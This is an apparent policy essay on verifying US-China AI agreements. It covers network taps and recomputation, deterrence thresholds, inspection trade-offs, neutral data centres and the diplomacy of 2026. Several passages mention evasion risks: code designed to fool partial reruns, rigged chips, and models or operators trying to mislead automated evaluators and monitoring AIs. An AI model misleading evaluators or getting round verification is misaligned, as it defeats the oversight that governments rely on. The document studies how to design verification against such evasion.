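The mathematics of recomputation has advanced faster than the engineering. Lucid reports that a review of the field by Amodo found significant progress on the algorithms but rated the security of the computers that rerun the work, the installation of taps and the physical protection of sites as "not on track". The review also found that red-teaming of recomputation had not started. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1 per cent. Nobody can confirm that this is achievable until someone has built a full system.

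Training is harder to check than inference. In inference, each question and answer is a small, complete job that the verifier can rerun. A training job can run for weeks while little data leaves the building, and the chips exchange enormous amounts of data with one another. The verifier would have to put the whole training cluster behind one set of taps or tap the much faster links between the chips. Amodo is investigating whether glass splitters work reliably at those speeds. Code and data could also be designed to fool a partial rerun, a problem that Baker and colleagues list and that the work on exact rounding does not solve.

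The taps work only if all communication passes through them. Radio signals, power lines and sound could carry some data past them. Cankaya thinks it more realistic to hold such leaks below a few thousand bits a second than to eliminate them. That limit would stop anyone from quickly sending out a large model, but not a short message. Intelligence agencies already use shielded rooms, but manufacturers make some of the parts in small numbers and largely by hand, so shielding thousands of racks would require a cheaper method.

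A treaty might also ban certain uses of an approved model, such as helping with cyberattacks. A perfect rerun would then prove which model produced an answer, but not whether the answer broke the rules. Cankaya expects AI systems inside the sealed room to make most of those judgements. They would have to be accurate and resistant to text written to mislead them.

Finally, the two sides need to agree on what a failed check means. A recorded answer may not match its rerun because the operator cheated, or because of a software bug, a missing log entry or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. If the verifier treated every mismatch as a violation, false accusations would soon wreck the agreement, but if it accepted every excuse, a cheat could blame faulty equipment. Cankaya proposes measuring how often honest systems fail and agreeing in advance on a series of increasingly detailed investigations,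 but does not specify what these would involve. The failure rates would have to come from long trials in working data centres.

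## How much certainty is enough, and what it costs in secrets

Equipment that misses some violations can still deter a government from cheating if the government expects cheating to leave it worse off. How often the equipment must catch violations depends on how much the government would gain from an undetected violation and how much it would suffer for a detected one.

### The chance of detection that deters a cheat

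Suppose that keeping an agreement is worth c to a state, that cheating is worth g if nobody detects it, and that cheating is worth l if somebody does. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth pl + (1 − p)g on average. The state does better to comply when that average is less than c, which means that

p > (g − c) / (g − l).

With c = 3, g = 5 and l = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 50 per cent. If undetected cheating is worth 101 instead of 5, the threshold is 98/100, or 98 per cent. Other changes move it as follows:

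| Case | c | g | l | Detection must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 5 | 1 | 50% |
| The agreement is worth more | 4 | 5 | 1 | 25% |
| Cheating pays more | 3 | 11 | 1 | 80% |
| Cheating pays enormously | 3 | 101 | 1 | 98% |
| Other states respond weakly | 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 80% |
| Cheating pays enormously, but the penalty is as large | 3 | 101 | −97 | 49.5% |

Most weapons give their owner an advantage that a rival can eventually match. But a state that expected AI to give it a permanent lead would include every later benefit of that lead in g, which could push the threshold towards 98 per cent. It would also have less to fear from punishment. Harack and colleagues point out that states cooperate partly because they expect to deal with one another again, and those future dealings might not matter to a state that nobody could ever overtake.

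A threshold of 98 per cent is very hard to meet. In the earlier illustration of overlapping checks, there was a 20 per cent chance that a single trick would defeat them all, so the chance of detection stayed below 80 per cent however many checks the verifier added. With c = 3 and l = 1, such checks would deter a cheat only if g were less than 11.

Harsher penalties lower the threshold, but only if the cheating state expects others to impose them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. A reputation for ignoring violations raises l, and once l reaches c, even certain detection does not deter cheating. Daley wants the parties to agree on penalties in advance, such as tighter inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets. These might deter a state that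 hoped for a few months' head start, but probably not one that hoped for permanent dominance.

False accusations also raise the threshold, because they make compliance less attractive. If an honest state has a 10 per cent chance of being penalised anyway, compliance in the starting case is worth 2.8 instead of 3, and the threshold rises from 50 to 55 per cent.

Nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight, according to Uppsala University (2026), which calls this a fragile political choice. One reason states make that choice may be that, under the formula, almost any chance of detection is enough when g is barely higher than c. Harack and colleagues give the example of the Biological Weapons Convention, which the great powers accepted without verification partly because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. The same powers considered chemical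 weapons more useful in war, and the Chemical Weapons Convention had to wait decades for a solution to the verification problem.

The formula covers only whether a state that has joined an agreement would cheat. If a state expects an open race to be worth more than c, it will refuse to join, and better checks won't change its mind. Daley makes this point about a country that is ahead in AI and thinks its lead will last.

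### Detection in time

Detection counts towards p only if it comes early enough to stop or offset the violation. Panda and McKeon describe the IAEA's central task as the timely detection of significant quantities of diverted nuclear material. Harack and colleagues add that a country's "break-out time", roughly how long it would need to build a bomb, affects how often inspectors have to look.

Suppose a forbidden AI training run takes six months, other states need two months to respond, and the checks have a 30 per cent chance of exposing the run in any month. The chance of exposing it during the six months is 1 − 0.7^6, or 88 per cent. But only the first four months leave time to respond, and the chance of exposing the run by then is 76 per cent. If better algorithms cut the run to three months, only the first month leaves time to respond, and the chance drops to 30 per cent, below the 50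 per cent threshold, even though the checks are the same.

To have a 98 per cent chance of exposing the run within four months, the checks would need a 62 per cent chance each month. Governments could instead prepare their responses beforehand. If they could then act within two weeks, the original checks would have five and a half months to expose the run, and about an 86 per cent chance of doing so.

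Waiting to verify an activity is one of the simplest ways to protect secrets, but it conflicts with the need for speed. Records of a training run are less sensitive a year later, when the methods in them are out of date, though by then the model has long been finished. Harack and colleagues list this delay as something states would have to negotiate.

### Coe and Vaynman's theory

Higher certainty usually requires more access, and access can be dangerous to grant. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this tradeoff is the main reason arms control is rare. They say fear of cheating doesn't explain the rarity by itself, because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect anything.

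In their model, one state may secretly arm and the other may monitor it. In each period, a secret effort costs k and has a chance λ of succeeding. If it fails, the monitoring state has a chance τ of discovering it. Success would bring the arming state a gain of G, compared with what it would have after being caught and punished. An agreement saves the two states S in total by sparing them the cost of arming and conflict. The arming state can receive up to the whole of this saving as a reward for complying, and loses the reward if the secret effort succeeds or is discovered. Leaving out a small discount for the future, the agreement can deter secret arming if

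[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

For example, let G = 50, k = 1 and S = 10. If a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, the monitoring state needs at least a 33 per cent chance of discovering an effort that has not yet succeeded. With the same values, if the chance of success is 20 per cent, the necessary chance of discovery rises to 87.5 per cent. A technology that states can develop quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

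This gives a minimum level of transparency. There is also a maximum, because monitoring may reveal weaknesses that the monitoring state could exploit in a war or an arms race. Above it, that state would gain more by breaking the agreement and using what it had learned than by complying. Because of this transparency-security trade-off, an agreement is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when both states can arm, as they could with AI.

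They also conclude that when monitoring reveals nothing useful except whether a state is complying, states can always reach an agreement, however tempting it is to cheat, because they have no reason to refuse more monitoring. Even a 98 per cent threshold would not prevent an agreement if the monitored state could safely give its rival enough access to reach it.

The weak point in this reasoning for AI is the assumption that enough access makes detection certain. An inspector who could visit every building in a country might still not know what its computers were running, or whether somebody had copied an AI model onto a portable drive. The reasoning also depends on everyone learning immediately when a secret effort succeeds, but a government that had secretly trained a powerful model might prefer to use it quietly.

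### Evidence from Iraq, the 1930s and the Cold War

Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors in the 1990s, although investigators later established that it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear for his own safety. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also provided his bodyguards, and his palaces were big enough to hide serious weapons work. Inspectors who searched them thoroughly would have learned how to attack him. His fear was reasonable, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he had weapons.

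Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but never aircraft or armies. Spies and newspapers could follow battleship construction, which took years and usually happened in the open. Checking aircraft and land forces would have required inspectors, and Britain did not want them to see how little it had. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. Ministers worried that France, which Britain had promised to defend, would stop believing the promise.

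The intermediate-range missile treaty of 1987 is the successful case. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors might learn about its stealth technology and radar. In the second round it asked for access to one missile factory. Inspection there was still difficult because, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had identical first stages. The negotiators settled on a sensor that could tell the two missiles apart and revealed little else. American officials accepted this arrangement knowing that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

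These cases show that the trade-off has mattered in different circumstances, and much of the evidence comes from what officials wrote at the time. They don't show how often it was decisive. Coe and Vaynman selected three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but other obstacles could have prevented agreements to limit much of that spending. The claim that full inspections would have prevented the 2003 war also assumes that the US government would have believed a clean result. Coe and Vaynman's evidence that a thorough search was feasible comes from the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion.

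Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics, but Coe and Vaynman argue that hardliners can block agreements mainly because governments are afraid to offer enough access to satisfy them. Yet their own account of the missile treaty suggests that politics can change how severe the trade-off seems to leaders. The Soviet leadership accepted inspections partly because it had concluded that its generals were using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. The country's missile secrets had changed little, but its leaders no longer thought inspections were dangerous.

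### Daley's argument about better monitoring

Daley's proposed agreement would have the United States and China declare large training runs, but neither would have to stop training. Each would get warning of what the other was doing. This is a more modest aim than a cap and probably easier to accept. A secretariat run by both governments would receive narrow reports on chip use, compare them with lists of chips, and ask for access if something looked wrong.

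Even narrow reports can reveal a lot when combined. A record of when chips were unavailable might show how reliable a country's computing base is. An analyst who combined that record with hiring notices, scientific papers, satellite images and electricity use might work out when a laboratory will finish its next model. This is why Daley thinks that improving one part of AI verification, such as the tools for finding violations, can make another part worse.

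Coe and Vaynman's minimum and maximum help show when this would happen. Suppose the verifier needs at least 20 types of data to detect cheating, and the other side can safely release up to 50. New analytical tools might let the verifier manage with 10 but also lower the safe limit to 15. The two states could still agree, though with less room to bargain. If the safe limit fell to 8, they could not agree at all. The outcome depends on whether the tools help honest verification more than they help spying, and Daley measures neither effect.

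Daley uses "filterability" to mean keeping the evidence of compliance separate from everything else. To test a check for this property, engineers would examine what it leaks when the verifier uses it repeatedly and combines the results with information from other sources. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but doesn't consider it proof that a whole system could withstand a state.

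### Putting rival inspectors inside the companies

One response to the trade-off is to accept the loss of secrets, as AI Frontiers does in proposing "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies, where they could read records but not change them. AI companies already save logs of their experiments, and the article says most also record employees' screens and keystrokes, which means much of the necessary monitoring already exists.

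Inspectors would suit rules that require judgement. To enforce a ban on automated AI research, they could start with the jobs that use the most computing power and ask what each was for. They could also limit how long AI agents work unattended, or examine the datasets used in later training to see which abilities a company was trying to improve. None of this can be done with a power meter, and it would be hard to do with automated tests.

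The inspectors would learn almost everything else too, including unpublished algorithms, business plans and weaknesses in the company's security. A commercial AI company's messages and code may also contain the defence secrets that a government most wants to protect. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI works with the defence contractor Anduril, Microsoft with Palantir, and Meta with Lockheed Martin.

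AI Frontiers replies that governments can steal most of this anyway. Staff move between companies and publish their research, insiders take bribes, and hackers get into networks. Harack and colleagues rightly agree that inspection would give away nothing new if spying had already revealed everything it might expose. But they think spying is unlikely to give reliable, continuing access to the details of all the work in a rival's data centres. A spy might steal a valuable algorithm and still know nothing about next month's training run. Inspectors would see both, even after the company had improved its security.

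The losses could also be unequal, because a company that is ahead has more to lose. Its government might want to make its secrets harder to steal instead of giving inspectors legal access to them. Inspectors who know how a data centre works could also help to sabotage it if the agreement collapsed. AI Frontiers itself says that states could attack each other's chips or poison their training data. If both sides were equally exposed, the threat might discourage cheating by lowering l, but it might also tempt whichever side could strike first to do so.

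Whole-lab inspection has a further drawback if either government is running a secret project. Inspectors would bring home the rival's best algorithms, and better algorithms reduce the number of hidden chips such a project needs. Inspection would therefore make hidden chips more dangerous, while relying on other methods to find them. For this, the article proposes audits of chip makers' production and sales, backed by satellite images and electricity records. Outside estimates of China's chips are still far too uncertain to dismiss the risk from hidden ones.

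American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases, and containers were X-rayed outside the Soviet missile factory, without revealing how to build the weapons. Inspecting a whole AI lab is closer to letting inspectors read the missile's blueprints. This weakens the article's final argument, that the warhead counts show future inspectors can check work logs in California and Shenzhen.

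### Checks that reveal only the result

The other response is to let the verifier see only whether a state kept a rule, as in the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose. Building and securing the centre would take a lot of engineering that whole-lab inspection would not need.

Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid the need for a trusted building, but Baker and colleagues find that ordinary inference is about 500,000 times faster than one zero-knowledge system on the same model and type of chip. They also note that several earlier systems reveal the model's structure, which developers often treat as a trade secret.

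*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads (2025)* describes related proposals from nuclear experts, in which states would commit to their declarations cryptographically and disclose the contents in stages. The paper treats such an exchange as a supplement to other forms of verification, because a cryptographic record can show that nobody has altered a declaration but not that the declaration was complete.

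Testing an AI model can involve more than running a fixed program on it. Scher and Thiergart point out that a good test may require repeated experiments and further training, with direct access to the weights. Few governments would let a rival's staff do this. Scher and Thiergart suggest the two sides might jointly build an "evaluations bot", an automated tester that both trust. It would have to be competent and resist attempts by a model or an operator to mislead it.

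| | Inspectors inside companies | Neutral data centre |
|---|---|---|
| **What the rival learns** | Nearly everything in the company's records | The result of each test |
| **Rules it suits best** | Those that need human judgement | Those that a program can test |
| **What is missing** | Permission, and trials against deception | Secure hardware, a building, and trusted tests |
| **Main way to cheat** | Keep the work out of the records | Keep the work out of the records, or rig the equipment |

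A state might accept inspectors for some work and insist on automated checks for the rest. Inspectors could read the logs of commercial research, for example, while automated checks in the neutral data centre tested models that contained government data. A company could then move forbidden research between the two categories, to wherever it was less likely to be detected.

### Who checks the checking equipment

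If the verifier keeps its tests secret, the developer has to run a program it can't inspect on its most valuable data. A dishonest verifier could say that a test looks for dangerous abilities but write it to find out something else.

Limiting each test to a yes or no answer greatly reduces the possible damage. At one bit per answer, a verifier running a thousand tests a day would need about 44 million years to copy a two-terabyte model. But one bit can reveal whether a model has learned to track submarines from sonar recordings. Harack and colleagues want researchers to develop "meta-evaluations", which would show that a secret test does what its author says, though they accept that these may never be perfect.

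The hardware raises the same problem. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can examine the full structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. The two sides could destroy and examine a random sample, but this works well only against widespread tampering. Destroying 60 chips from a batch of 1,000 would expose at least one rigged chip about 96 per cent of the time if 50 were rigged, but only 6 per cent of the time if one were. A single rigged chip might be enough to steal secrets from a neutral data centre.

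Simple devices outside the AI chips would be easier to trust, because they don't need the most advanced manufacturing. The two countries could make them together in an older factory, with engineers from each side watching the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a gateway that doesn't even need a processor both sides trust. But the gateway supplies only raw evidence, which someone still has to analyse on a machine both sides trust.

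Whole-lab inspection also has this problem, though less obviously. Inspectors would rely on logs from systems the company operates, and might use the company's AI agents to search them. A company helping its government to cheat could leave a project out of the logs or instruct the agents to overlook it. Inspectors could bring their own AI, as the article suggests, but the company would worry about what information that AI was sending out of the lab.

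A neutral organisation could hold the secrets and report only on compliance. Coe and Vaynman agree that this would avoid the trade-off in principle, but both sides would have to believe that the organisation was impartial and that the other side's spies had not infiltrated it. What happened to the inspectors in Iraq gives governments good reason to doubt this.

### Military work

AI Frontiers limits its proposal to AI companies. If armed forces could use their own chips without restriction, a government could move a forbidden project to a military base. In the earlier example of hidden chips, 5 per cent of the world's stock was enough for a dangerous training run after about seven and a half months. A military exemption of that size would leave the same computing power unchecked, and the state wouldn't have to hide it.

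Some agreements have not opened military sites to inspection. Coe and Vaynman note that the nuclear deal with Iran provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Inspectors who visited those bases might have collected information useful for bombing them. The omission was tolerable because a bomb also needs nuclear material, which inspectors could track at the civilian plants. For AI, the closest equivalent would be to control the supply of chips so tightly that the armed forces never had enough for a forbidden run. That would be difficult once the armed forces legitimately needed large numbers of chips.

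Privacy-preserving checks could cover military data centres in principle, but militaries may not want a rival to know where the data centres are. Harack and colleagues suggest building some of them in containers. Both sides would inspect and seal a container full of chips, and its owner would then move it to a secret location, where monitoring equipment would continue to report on the chips' work. Researchers still have to establish whether this is feasible. The equipment would have to send its reports without revealing the location, and an inspector who suspected a broken seal could not visit the site to check.

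Governments could also make inspections less threatening by keeping AI chips away from other sensitive equipment, as Harack and colleagues recommend. A building that contains only AI chips has fewer secrets to expose than one that also houses a radar laboratory. Separating the two costs little if planners do it before construction, but much more if they have to move the laboratory afterwards. Separation would not help with software inside weapons, because the behaviour the verifier wants to check is itself the secret.

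### The case against planning for the worst

Panda and McKeon warn against designing verification around the worst case, but they recognise why governments do it. American planners never stopped worrying about a Soviet first strike, and governments now worry that a rival will reach some decisive level of AI first.

The threshold formula gives a much higher figure when cheating is assumed to bring enormous gains. In the original example, an undetected violation was worth 5 if it brought an ordinary advantage and 101 if it brought enormous gains, such as a permanent lead. If a violator is certain of such gains, the threshold is 98 per cent. If the violator sees only a 10 per cent chance of them, undetected cheating is worth 14.6 on average and the threshold falls to 85 per cent. At a 1 per cent chance, it falls to 60 per cent. A government that insists on 98 per cent in every case may reject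 an agreement that would have worked, or demand so much access that its rival refuses.

This argument is good when a permanent lead is unlikely, but much weaker when such a lead is a serious possibility. If the chance is 50 per cent, the threshold is already 96 per cent. The threshold also depends on the cheat's own estimate of that chance, which the verifier can only guess. A reckless or badly informed leader might put it at 50 per cent when experts put it at 1 per cent.

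Anyone who considers the worst case under an agreement should also consider the worst case without one. Refusing an imperfect agreement may mean an unrestricted race, in which a rival could openly seek the same permanent lead. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of secretly gaining that lead under an agreement and a 20 per cent chance of gaining it in an open race. The agreement is then safer on this count, even though it would fail a test that demanded 98 per cent detection. Someone who thinks their own country would almost certainly win the race would put the rival's chance in an open race lower.

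Daley proposes a way to base these arguments on evidence. Before testing a verification system, the two sides would agree on what a cheat could plausibly do. Independent teams would then repeat the tests and publish how uncertain the results were, while a panel with security clearances from both governments handled methods too sensitive to release. In the debates over nuclear test bans, opponents could argue that a huge underground cavity might muffle an explosion, and supporters could reply that one would be hard to dig in secret. Tests on AI data centres could provide estimates of an evasion method's cost and chance of success. The governments would still have to decide how much remaining risk to accept.

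## Whether verification is the obstacle, or time and political will

The United States and China discussed AI several times in 2026 but did not reach the question of how much certainty an agreement would need. People who see verification as the main obstacle believe that states would agree to limits on AI if they could check compliance. *AI needs trust*, an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says the major obstacle to an agreement is that no signatory can be confident the others are keeping it. Others think governments do not want limits enough, or that AI is advancing too fast for anyone to finish the checks.

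### What the bottleneck claim predicts

An agreement of this kind needs both political will and a means of checking compliance. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that governments will want limits soon enough, and an independent 30 per cent chance that adequate checks will exist. The chance of both is 3 per cent. Research that raised the chance of adequate checks to 80 per cent would raise the chance of an agreement only to 8 per cent. But if the chance of political will were 60 per cent, the same research would raise the chance of an agreement from 18 to 48 per cent.

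If verification is the main obstacle today, we should expect governments to fund research into better checks and to propose specific limits but fail to agree on how to check them, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did when they disagreed over whether to allow three or seven inspections. If political will is missing, we should expect governments to propose few limits, agree mainly to measures that barely constrain them, and object to limits for reasons that inspections could not resolve.

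### The diplomacy of 2026

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, released a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now. The employees said competition prevented any company or country from slowing down alone, and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) found much the same view among the people leading AI development.

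The letter is some evidence for the bottleneck claim, because its signatories know the technology well and think the tools are missing. But they don't speak for governments, and they asked for governance tools as well as technical ones.

In September, American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then visited Washington, where he and Donald Trump agreed on a continuing dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed the channel, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue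 amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.)

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes these measures as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Lonergan argues that they are not arms control because they restrain neither country's AI and include no verification or enforcement.

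The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the understanding once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering major military operations. The second description is much narrower and might exclude an armed drone's choice of a single target.

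Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding is also a rule about how weapons behave, which is the hardest kind to verify. It extends an idea the two countries accepted for nuclear weapons in 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use them.

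On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to conclude during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would have four parts: people would be able to tell when AI goes wrong and step in; developers would disclose risks and report incidents; independent experts would check how developers manage those risks; and AI would serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The third part comes closest to verification, but it concerns experts checking companies and does not say how states would check one another.

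| | Content | Means of checking agreed |
|---|---|---|
| July letter | A request for tools to slow AI development if necessary | None; the signatories want governments to help develop them |
| September summit | A dialogue and an incident channel | None |
| Shenzhen meeting | Human involvement in military decisions | None announced |
| Manchester Compact | Four principles, still a proposal | None so far; independent experts would check developers |

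These events suggest that verification is not the only obstacle. Governments have not publicly argued over inspections because none has publicly proposed a limit that would require them. This is weak evidence on its own, since governments may avoid proposing limits they think nobody could check.

The reasons American officials give are more informative. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recounts that in September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan (2026) adds that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, which is a bad sign for the Manchester Compact.

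Better network taps would not address Kratsios's objection, which is to international control itself. They might partly address Trump's, because a limit that both countries verifiably kept could leave the United States ahead. But the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to AI chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, which suggests that Washington wants to widen its lead as well as protect it.

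Chinese state media and commentators are suspicious of Washington too. Asia Times reported in July that they thought it wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race, and that they expected it to tighten its controls on China anyway. Proof that a Chinese data centre was following the rules would do little to change their minds.

### Who keeps the lead

Even with good verification, much would remain to negotiate, as the AI Futures Project's Plan A shows. Under that plan, the United States and China take joint control of new AI chips. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan's designers confuse a shared interest with a bargain that both sides would accept. The plan gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up. Those terms might attract Beijing, but they are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing, in turn,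 would see an agreement that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

Friedman concludes that verification "cannot create a bargaining range" while one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable. A bargaining range is the set of terms that both sides prefer to having no agreement. Suppose the United States expects an unrestricted race to be worth 7 to it, and China expects it to be worth 4. An agreement must then be worth at least 11 in total for both to accept it. It would be worth 14 if both sides kept it, but fear of cheating makes it look worth only 10. In this case, good verification can create a bargaining range by removing that fear.

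Verification can't make an agreement better than a race if even a perfectly kept agreement would be worth only 10. It also can't if China becomes confident of catching up and values the race at 8, because the two sides would then need 15 between them. Friedman is therefore right about disputes over the distribution of power, but verification can still help when distrust makes an agreement look worse than a race.

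In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of the AI Futures Project's plan questions its assumption that China will accept very intrusive terms because it fears falling behind. The critic puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, notes that China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else, and doubts that Beijing will believe it is about to be overtaken.

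One of the plan's authors conceded that this would weaken China's reason to agree, but replied that if China were catching up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is plausible, but it implies that the leading country will usually be the reluctant one. It needs some other reason to sign, such as fear of losing control of its own AI, and inspecting a rival's chips does not create that fear.

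### Who sets the thresholds and judges the evidence

Even if both sides could see everything, they would still have to decide what to forbid. In one example from Plan A, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think the work is safe, and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents "bargain and threaten" until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. The critic objects that the plan gives no procedure for settling such disputes, although settling them is much of what treaties are for.

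Friedman describes a proposal to put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where they would be deliberately vulnerable. Each country could destroy the other's AI chips, but would lose its own as a result. The idea resembles nuclear deterrence, but submarines carrying nuclear missiles are hard to find and can retaliate after an attack. Because the data centres would be in known places, each side would be tempted to strike first in a crisis.

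The evidence would also be less clear than in the nuclear case, where radar can show both sides that missiles are in the air. The critic compares a warning about dangerous AI to an announcement by a panel of experts, known for disagreeing, that somebody may have launched a missile. Better verification can reduce doubt about what a company trained, but it can't settle whether the result is dangerous. Leaders who disagree about the danger may interpret the same data in opposite ways.

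The author who replied said the team had debated how much structure to impose and thought its choice was best. The author added that research visible to everyone, combined with the mutual threat, would already be better than the present situation, and that the team would accept a better institution if somebody designed one. The critic answered that the lack of rules would deter governments from joining. A leader would have to accept the definite new danger of a rival being able to cripple the economy, in exchange for protection from an AI danger that seems vague and uncertain.

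That answer is convincing for the plan as it stands, but governments could add a dispute procedure without changing the technology. Friedman suggests third-party dispute resolution, limited inspections, concessions that either side could reverse, and notice periods for withdrawal. The two countries would still have to agree on who would settle disputes.

Verification can also create political opposition. The critic warns that under Plan A governments could read almost everything people ask AI systems to do, because monitoring equipment would have access to the unencrypted traffic. The plan includes privacy protections for some AI use, but the critic sees nothing that would make governments keep those protections in place. The author replied that the plan would still work if it protected a much larger share of use. Cankaya's design, in which the taps send out only hashes, might also reduce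 this concern, though operators would still keep the underlying data for a time.

Friedman adds that neither government could create all this by decree. In the United States, private companies own the data centres, Congress controls spending, courts protect property, and the Senate must approve formal treaties. China can direct companies more easily but is badly suited to independent audits of its own officials. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands supply essential parts of the chip industry and would want something in return for helping.

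The plan's authors are not confident either. According to Friedman, they individually give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening and, if it does, a roughly 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Together these figures imply a chance of about 2 to 8 per cent that it happens and survives intact for ten years. Such low odds do not show that the plan is a bad recommendation, but they do show how much besides verification has to go right.

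### Grace's doubt that coordination is so hard

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions whether the politics is as difficult as people assume. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei had all said that AI posed a huge and imminent risk. Grace asks whether a pause would fail to happen if these four decided together they wanted one, and whether people with their money, skill and connections would be unable to work out the verification. An agreement would also need China's leader, but Grace sees no reason to assume that he can't be persuaded or has nothing to gain.

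The post is short and consists mostly of questions, so it challenges a common assumption without establishing the opposite. Later events give it mixed support. According to IFP, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have since said publicly that they would support managing the pace of AI development. But no joint slowdown had followed by early December. This suggests either that the obstacles are real or, as Grace suspects, that these leaders are not trying very hard.

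Coordination should be easier within one country than between countries. IFP thinks the United States could enforce limits on its own companies today without new technology, because companies that broke them would face legal action. The United States has not imposed such limits, partly because they might put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. Verification might therefore also affect domestic politics, by removing the argument that restraint at home only helps China.

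### How better checks could change the politics

IFP argues that political will and verification are not independent, although the calculation at the start of this section treated them as if they were. A reliable agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. Better technology would let governments restrict only the most dangerous work. Without it, IFP warns, "pacing" AI "could become a euphemism for pausing it".

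On this view, political will depends on how much a country would have to give up. A president who would never close the country's data centres might accept a rule that affected a small part of their work, but an adviser can't offer that rule if nobody can check compliance. This could also explain why no government has proposed such a limit, so the lack of proposals in 2026 fits the claim that verification is the main obstacle better than it first appears.

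The argument lacks an example of a new AI verification method changing a government's position. The history of the nuclear test ban gives the argument limited support, since better seismology removed a credible objection but did not lead to a comprehensive treaty for decades.

The case for doing the research early is stronger because it doesn't assume that better checks would create political will. Political attention often rises after a crisis and then fades. If an opening lasts one year and the checks take three years to build, a government that starts building them when the opening begins will finish two years too late. IFP adds that a frightened public may demand quick action, and that leaders without careful options could choose crude ones, such as banning new data centres.

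People who disagree about the politics can agree that verification research is worthwhile. Friedman thinks Plan A misunderstands geopolitics, but calls the research a sensible investment and favours starting with crisis hotlines, shared tests for catastrophic abilities, and managed access to declared civilian chips. The incident channel agreed in September is a small step of that kind.

### Lead times and the pace of AI

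METR, which tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software tasks. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. In August, IFP was still using a doubling time of seven months.

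The table compares estimates of how long verification would take with how much task length would grow over the same period if either rate continued. The figures for inspectors and security inside chips come from Scher and Thiergart, those for data centres from Harack and colleagues, and the one for Plan A from Friedman.

| Checks | Time needed | Growth if tasks double every 7 months | Growth if they double every 3.6 months |
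|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Under 1 year | Up to 3-fold | Up to 10-fold |
| A few key data centres | About 1 year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
| A more robust system covering more compute | 1–3 years | 3- to 35-fold | 10- to 1,000-fold |
| Plan A's worldwide system | About 3 years | 35-fold | 1,000-fold |
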